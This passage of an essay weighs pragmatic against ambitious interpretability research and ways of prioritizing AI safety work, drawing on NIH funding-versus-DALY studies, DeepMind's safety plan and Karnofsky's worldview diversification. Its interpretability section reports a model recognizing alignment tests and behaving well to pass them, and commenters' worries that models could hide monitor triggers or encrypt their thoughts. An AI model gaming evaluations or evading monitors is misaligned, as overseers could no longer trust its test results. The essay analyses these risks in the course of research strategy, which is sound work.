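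Wentworth basically agreed. He thought 90% of interpretability research was bad, usually because of streetlighting, but that the field rewarded bad work less than other parts of alignment did. He said interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if people had about ten times more time than they seemed to have. Gao replied that he was glad they agreed it might be on track, but did not mention the condition about time.

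That condition matters because, if powerful AI is four years away, Wentworth's estimate implies that a full explanation would take about forty years and arrive too late. So his remark doesn't show that Anthropic's team should have kept its earlier focus, since it could equally support a different approach to alignment or efforts to slow AI down. One commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post drew the latter conclusion and suggested that interpretability researchers consider activism and policy.

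Faster research could have the same effect as more time. A commenter on Gao's post thought a promising agenda should be able to produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. If AI systems made interpretability research ten times faster, that would make up for the lack of time in Wentworth's estimate.

Nanda and colleagues want their work to pay off within about ten years, and they especially value work that would help if powerful AI arrives in two to five years. But they say they would still favor quick feedback if powerful AI were 20 years away, because they think long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps and researchers learn faster when they can check each one. A critic who calls them biased would have to show that they overestimate how much quick feedback helps.

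Suppose, using invented numbers, that a full explanation would remove 60% of the risk from hidden misbehavior if researchers finished it in time, and none otherwise, while practical monitors would certainly remove 10%. The full explanation is then the better choice only if it has more than a one-in-six chance of being finished in time.

If unfinished work toward a full explanation would still remove 5% of the risk, the threshold falls to one in eleven. If unfinished work would remove none of the risk but the monitors would remove only 2%, because the most dangerous systems could evade them, the threshold falls to one in thirty. Someone who thinks a full explanation has a 10% chance of being finished in time would choose the monitors in the original example and the full explanation in both variations.

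### What can partial understanding miss?

The best evidence for practical work in Nanda and colleagues' post comes from Anthropic's existing alignment tests, which stopped working on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. Lindsey's team found a pattern in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, misaligned behavior reappeared at a rate of about 8%.

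The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and they got the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better. The result is evidence that partial understanding can be useful before it is complete.

But Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern might have contained something related to misbehavior. If so, subtracting it could have caused some of the behavior that the subtraction seemed to reveal. They don't think this happened, but ruling it out completely would require knowing more about what the pattern does inside the model.

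Gao thinks deeper understanding matters most in cases like this, where different explanations predict the same outward behavior. He compares it to debugging a program. A programmer can print a few values and guess what went wrong, or use a debugger, which shows what the program does at each step and often reveals that several of the programmer's assumptions were false. Gao also expects very powerful AI to differ greatly from present models. Researchers who know why a method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

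Nanda and colleagues have a different threat model and predict nearly the opposite. If powerful AI comes soon, they expect the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to today's language models. They accept that someone who expects something wildly different should be less excited about their approach, but also about almost all experimental safety research.

People also disagree about what will happen once developers rely on monitors. One commenter on Gao's post argued that practical interpretability can only go so far, because developers who use a warning signal to correct a model give it an incentive to hide whatever sets off the signal. Another commenter said that, in the worst case, a model could encrypt its thoughts and pass every test until it was too late. These dangers are reasons to want an explanation detailed enough to show where a problem comes from.

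Full understanding might not provide that assurance, though. A third commenter pointed out that being certain of the answer to even one question about a model requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. This could require understanding every detail of the model, which is more than one person can hold in mind. If the person accepts an answer that is probably right, the ambitious approach starts to resemble the pragmatic one. Gao himself says full understanding might be impossible, but thinks the possible benefit justifies the attempt.

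The shift to practical uses makes sense for someone who thinks time is short, incomplete explanations already reduce risk, and dangerous systems will resemble present ones closely enough for monitors to catch many of their failures. The case against it depends on there being enough time, or enough help from AI, to make a full explanation feasible. It is strongest for someone who also fears a system that can defeat any monitor built on partial knowledge.

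### Ngo's broader criticism of practical research

In a comment on Nanda and colleagues' post, Richard Ngo objected to their way of choosing research, arguing that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. He thought that Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do because they enjoy it.

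Ngo also wrote that much of the safety field seemed to have given up on solving alignment. Rohin Shah replied that many people believe a series of partial improvements can greatly reduce the risk, and asked Ngo to say so when a criticism depended on rejecting that belief. Shah had assumed from the kind of research Ngo preferred that he thought catastrophe was likely, but Ngo put the chance below 50%. Ngo did not think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence, but he doubted that work without scientific principles behind it could be relied on to do more good than harm.

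In August 2026, Ngo made a much broader charge in *What just happened?*, an essay on what he calls *pragmatic alignment*. He argues that researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic advanced AI's abilities while describing the work as safety research. His main example is training models on human feedback. Some researchers justified this as a step toward supervising AI whose work people can't easily check, but it also helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

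Ngo thinks people can easily talk themselves into such projects. The future could unfold in many ways, so someone who wants to do a piece of research can usually find a scenario in which it reduces risk. He says money, prestige and the wish to have an impact affected these judgments, and admits that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. This differs from a streetlight accusation because he describes people seeking influence and fears their work will cause harm.

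Ngo wrote the essay before Lindsey's update, and he praises the early work of Anthropic's interpretability team, but his argument could apply to the shift to practical uses. If a company uses a more capable model because it has a monitor, the monitor might increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Monitoring does have an advantage over many of the plans he criticizes, because people can test some of its benefits within a year or two. Ngo wants people to state the beliefs their decisions depend on and to acknowledge when those beliefs prove false, which is useful whether or not he is right about motives.

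### What would point to measurability bias?

The longest period Lindsey mentions, 18 months, doesn't end until June 2028, so Anthropic's team still has time to say how often its monitors would have to miss deliberately hidden misbehavior before it concluded that they could not address the failures it fears most. If the monitors failed that test while their scores on easier ones kept rising, and the team went on improving those scores without giving a new reason, measurability bias would become a much more plausible explanation.

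Nanda and colleagues describe a similar danger. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception. They therefore advise researchers to keep asking how a proxy task could differ from the real goal, and to replace the task when it no longer measures progress toward that goal. Continuing to use a test that makes a method look better than it is would be stronger evidence of bias than simply using tests.

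The team's rules for dropping projects are another place to look for a streetlight effect. In exploratory work, they aim to learn within about two weeks whether a direction is working, and they recommend stopping if no proxy task can be found after a limited extension. They allow more time where experiments are slow, and let researchers try a new approach to the same hard problem. One commenter suggested also making an exception when a researcher can explain why a good test is hard to find and why the problem is still worth pursuing. Nanda or a colleague called this reasonable but a high bar. If a team kept records of dropped projects, outsiders could see whether it ever granted such exceptions.

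The clearest case to watch is Nanda and colleagues' decision to postpone work on detecting deception in future models that may reason in lists of numbers instead of words. They consider this problem extremely important, but think too little is known about what the models will look like to study it productively yet, so they would rather wait for better examples. This is a sensible plan if they take up the problem when suitable models arrive. If they still preferred easier problems then, without having changed their minds about the danger or the difficulty, the delay would look much more like searching under the streetlight.

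## What would an agreed ranking of risks settle, and what can be done without one?

Most of these disputes stem from disagreement about how much of the risk lies in each area, so an agreed ranking of AI risks might end them. Medical research has something close to such a ranking. Epidemiologists estimate how much harm each disease does, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, reports its spending on individual diseases.

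### Research money and years of healthy life

The usual measure of harm is the *disability-adjusted life year*, or DALY. Each year of life lost to early death counts as 1 DALY, and each year lived with an illness counts as that illness's weight, from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). A death that comes 20 years early counts as 20 DALYs, the same as 40 people having an illness with a weight of 0.5 for a year.

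In 1999 Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe compared NIH funding for 29 diseases with several measures of burden. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) predicted funding best, but explained only 39% of its variation. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) repeated the comparison with funding from 2006 and found that DALYs explained 33%. AIDS received about $2.5 billion more than its burden predicted, and diabetes $390 million more. Depression received $719 million less, injuries $691 million less and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease $613 million less.

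The original three researchers revisited the question in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021), which covers 46 diseases. The correlation between a disease's burden in DALYs and its funding was 0.30 in 2008 and 0.34 in 2019. A disease's 2008 funding was a much better predictor of its 2019 funding, explaining 88% of the variation on its own. Diseases whose burden had grown the most did not receive noticeably larger funding increases.

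*The persistence of very low correlations* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) found an even weaker match. It left out HIV, whose low burden and very high funding distort the comparison. For the other 26 conditions, DALYs explained an average of 13% of the variation in funding between 1994 and 2019. The match got worse after 2016, when the government sharply increased spending on Alzheimer's disease. Some researchers responded by mentioning Alzheimer's in grants that had little to do with it.

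A critic of the NIH can therefore name a disease and an amount of money, and a defender has to give a reason for the difference. The people who argued about Wentworth's essay had no such figures.

### What remains in dispute

The DALY measures importance, but the best use of money also depends on tractability. *Disease Funding and NIH Priority Setting* (Johnson, 1998) reports that the NIH said it followed scientific opportunity, while its critics thought spending often followed politics. Gillum and colleagues agree that nobody should expect funding to match burden perfectly, because research quality and the chance of a discovery also matter.

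Ballreich and colleagues reply that if the NIH followed scientific opportunity, funding should shift as some fields open up and others stall, but the pattern hardly changed in 11 years. They doubt that the same diseases remained the most promising to study for so long. This is evidence that habit influences the budget as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular disease gets too much. For example, comparing HIV funding with HIV's own burden leaves out the hepatitis C treatments that HIV research helped produce.

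Successful research can also make its own funding look excessive. HIV's share of the US disease burden fell by 40% between 2008 and 2019, and Ballreich and colleagues could not determine how much of that fall was due to earlier funding. If research caused much of it, HIV looks overfunded partly because the research succeeded. AI safety would have the same problem, because an area would no longer seem to need research once researchers had made it safe.

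People also have to agree on what to count. The figures below come from dividing the 2006 funding by the burden estimates that Gillum and colleagues used:

| Condition | NIH funding per death | NIH funding per DALY |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | $335,000 | $73 |
| AIDS | $207,000 | $4,980 |
| Breast cancer | $13,500 | $1,050 |
| Injuries | $1,950 | $79 |
| COPD | $510 | $41 |

Depression looks better funded than AIDS when funding is compared with deaths alone, but far worse funded when disability counts too. COPD looks underfunded by either measure, so a critic can say so without first deciding how to weigh death against disability.

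The weights are debatable as well. Early estimates gave blindness a weight of about 0.6, so a thousand people who were blind for a year counted as 600 lost years of healthy life. The Global Burden of Disease 2010 study lowered the weight to 0.195, and *The Lancet Global Health Commission on Global Eye Health* notes that the apparent importance of cataracts then fell substantially. *The Peter Watson Memorial Lecture "Vision for the World"* attributes the change to the survey question, which had asked who was more disabled and now asked who was less healthy. Many people answered that blind people were perfectly healthy and just couldn't see. The World Health Organization later settled on 0.338.

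Early versions of the DALY also gave extra weight to years of life around age 25 and less weight to future harm. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* explains that the 2010 study dropped both adjustments. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a thousand healthy years lost 30 years from now would count as about 410. Choosing whether to discount future harm from AI would greatly affect how present harms compare with a catastrophe in 2056.

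AI safety has no accepted counterpart to the DALY. Hospitals record deaths from lung disease, but nobody can count deaths from an AI takeover that hasn't happened, and forecasters still disagree after months of organized discussion. People who disagree about the ranking can still make their disagreement easier to resolve, or decide what to do despite it.

### Making the charge conditional

An accuser can say that an area gets too much effort *if* a particular threat model is right. Suppose that in the two-area model, the field gives 60 of its 100 units of effort to the measurable area, M, and 40 to the hard area, H. This split is best if 65% of the risk lies in M, so the accuser can say that the field should move effort to H if M holds less than 65% of the risk. The optimist can check the arithmetic and accept this claim, but still oppose the move because she puts 80% of the risk in M.

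The condition must also cover tractability. If H were ten times harder than the model assumes, the threshold would fall from 65% to 21%. Someone who attributed half the risk to M and thought H was that hard should want M to have 92 units. An accuser who mentioned only the 65% threshold could persuade this person to move effort in the wrong direction.

Ryan Kidd came close to offering such a condition in the 2024 dispute. He said he would give up on debate if he were confident that theory ruled out a patchwork of imperfect methods. Wentworth could have accepted that condition and argued that it was met. They would then have been discussing whether patchworks can work rather than why people like Bob keep going.

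This approach takes almost no effort, but it is more useful when the condition is precise. "If alignment is hard" could mean many things, whereas "if models can learn to evade a monitor while passing every test of it that developers now run" describes something researchers can try to produce. Even a precise condition doesn't settle what a funder should do while nobody knows whether it holds.

### Publishing the assumptions behind a plan

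Researchers can be equally explicit about their own work, and Jha and colleagues advise them to state the commitments behind their idea of alignment. Google DeepMind did much of this in its plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The plan assumes that developers will keep building AI in broadly the current way, that its abilities will not stop at the human level, that very powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, and that AI may speed up its own development.

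DeepMind also assumes *approximate continuity*, meaning that AI's general abilities will not jump suddenly if computing power, data and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be fast. If AI systems take over the research, the effort could grow enormously within months, and abilities could grow with it. As evidence for continuity, Shah and colleagues report that they searched for tasks on which models had gone from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step and found only a few. In the two cases they describe, the newer model was trained with roughly ten times as much computing power.

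DeepMind assumes that powerful AI may come soon, so its plan favors methods that developers can quickly add to current systems. Shah and colleagues think slower research, such as agent foundations, is also worth funding, but they leave it out of the main plan.

Continuity supports postponing some work. For each risk, DeepMind either starts research now or waits for more evidence about the ability that would cause it. Shah and colleagues point out that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire, and that defenses are easier to design once people know how an ability will arise. They postpone work on the new dangers that superintelligence would bring, on AI that edits its own internal parameters, and on *goal drift*, in which a system learns so much while in use that its goals change. They judged that the models of early 2025 learned far too little during use for goal drift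 to occur, and recommended tracking this ability to notice if the danger became more plausible.

A pessimist may think most of the risk is in the postponed part. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised DeepMind for publishing its reasoning but called the continuity assumption "scary as all hell". He argued that behavior can change abruptly even when abilities grow smoothly, because some strategies become worthwhile only once a system is good enough to carry them out. He also objected that people can see a danger coming and still not be ready when it arrives.

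Suppose a defense takes four years to develop and the danger becomes foreseeable two years ahead. Researchers who wait for that warning will finish two years late, even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. DeepMind expects AI to speed up safety research too. But if AI makes all research five times faster, the defense takes almost ten months and the warning comes less than five months ahead. Waiting works only if AI speeds up safety research much more than the research that creates the danger. Shah and colleagues say it is hard to predict which will benefit more in the long run.

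The objection is strong for defenses that take a long time to build and much weaker for those that developers can add in a few weeks. DeepMind could answer part of it by estimating, for each postponed risk, how long a defense would take to build and how much warning people would get.

Publishing assumptions doesn't make them true, and a company can choose convenient ones, as the executive Sam does in Wentworth's story. But Mowshowitz could criticize a particular assumption without speculating about anyone's motives. The published list of postponed risks also lets outsiders check whether DeepMind takes them up when the evidence it is waiting for appears.

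### Rating areas one at a time

Andrew Critch rated ten research areas in a public table in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He gave each area a score out of ten for how much new work in it would help prevent an existential catastrophe, and another for how much a researcher would learn from it about the problem. He also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective but explained them area by area.

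Critch gave interpretability and accountability (ways to hold the makers and users of AI responsible for what it does) 8 each for helpfulness. He thought technical research helps most when it shows that AI companies could meet a future demand, because governments rarely require things that look impossible. He gave only 1 to robustness, the study of how to keep AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions. He did not consider it neglected, because companies need robust products anyway.

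Critch gave agent foundations, the kind of theory many pessimists want more of, 3 for helpfulness but 8 for educational value, his highest score in that category. Part of his case for learning it is that if AI systems perform some operation a million times, even 55% confidence that none of them causes a disaster requires each one to be about 99.99994% safe. He scored it low for helpfulness partly because he fears people could misuse the results, for example to manipulate public opinion.

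Readers could therefore dispute individual scores. One reader, who had worked for a medical-equipment company, liked Critch's way of choosing topics but thought it led to different scores. Regulators already make such companies document every step of development and can keep a product off the market. Regulators could do the same to AI companies without any new research, so this reader ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability lower. Another reader noticed that a low score could mean either that an area does little or that it does both good and harm, and wanted the table to distinguish the two.

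The first objection would be hard to make against an average of fifty people's ratings, because nobody would know which argument had produced the number. But Critch's scores can't determine how to divide a budget. They don't measure shares of the risk, so an area with an 8 doesn't necessarily deserve twice as much money as one with a 4. His forecast that interpretability would be much less neglected by 2030 is also harder to check than it looks. By neglect he meant too little technical progress rather than too little attention, so the large number of interpretability papers since his forecast doesn't prove him right.

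### Dividing effort between rival views

A funder has to spend its money before anyone settles these arguments. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, faced a wider version of this problem when choosing among causes as different as global health, farm animals and catastrophic risks. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) estimates that a dollar spent on corporate campaigns could spare more than 200 hens from cages, while an excellent health charity could save a year of human life for about $100. The campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a chicken's life matters as much as a year of a person's, but no good if chickens can't suffer in a way that matters.

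Open Philanthropy put substantial resources behind each view it found highly plausible. Karnofsky thought this made sense when the funder is very unsure which view is right and extra money in any one cause soon achieves less. He supposed that ten times the money does only twice the good. If one of ten causes is five times as good as each of the others, putting everything into it achieves 10 units of good, while spreading the money evenly achieves 14. Spreading stops being better once the best cause is nine times as good as each of the others, and Karnofsky accepted that the argument fails when one view's opportunities are better by orders of magnitude.

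He also imagined people with different values agreeing, before they know which of them will be rich, that whoever gets the money will spend some of it on the others' causes. He reckoned that keeping this promise would leave the rich person 50% worse off and the others far better off.

In the two-area model, a funder who trusts the optimist and the pessimist equally can average their views and assign half the risk to each area. The best split is then about 48 units for M and 52 for H.

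| Split (M / H) | Risk removed, by the optimist's account | Risk removed, by the pessimist's account | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75.5 / 24.5 (optimist's choice) | 80% | 36% | 58% |
| 48 / 52 (compromise) | 76% | 50% | 63% |
| 20 / 80 (pessimist's choice) | 55% | 55% | 55% |

By their own estimates, the optimist gives up about 4 percentage points and the pessimist about 5. Both should prefer this split to tossing a coin for control of the whole budget, which would give the optimist an average of 68% and the pessimist 46%. The funder could also give each of them 50 units to spend freely. The optimist would put all of hers into M and the pessimist all of his into H. This would produce almost the same split without requiring them to agree.

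Equal trust is only an example, and a funder who trusted the optimist three times as much as the pessimist would give M 60 units. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) proposed dividing money according to how plausible each view is, how much is at stake if it is right, and what fair agreements its supporters might have made. Counting a view's supporters would be a poor way to judge its plausibility in AI safety, because if people without quick results leave the field, optimists will outnumber pessimists whichever side is right.

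Compromise works in this example because the first units in each area do the most good. It fails if only a large, concentrated effort can solve the hard problem. Suppose again that work on H achieves nothing until H has 90 units, and then removes all of its risk. The 52 units that the compromise gives to H would be wasted. Both the optimist and the pessimist would then prefer putting everything into M, which would remove 79% of the total risk by the optimist's account and 20% by the pessimist's, while the compromise would remove 68% and 17%. The funder who trusts them equally should give H the full 90 units, which removes an average of 66% across the two accounts. If she can't afford that, she could look for partners to share the cost, or spend the money on M.

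Compromise also breaks down when one side thinks the other's work does harm. Suppose the pessimist believes that each unit of work on M adds half a percentage point to the total risk, perhaps because it makes models better at deceiving their overseers. By his account, the 48 units for M add 24 points, so the compromise removes only 26% of the risk, while giving everything to H would remove 51%. He would no longer think agreement was worth giving the optimist her share, and he might spend his own money trying to stop her work.

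The two could still bargain over which projects in M to fund. The pessimist may object to making models more accurate but not to removing dangerous material from their training data. If the optimist thinks removing that material is nearly as useful as improving accuracy, she can fund it instead, and the pessimist will have no reason to oppose her.
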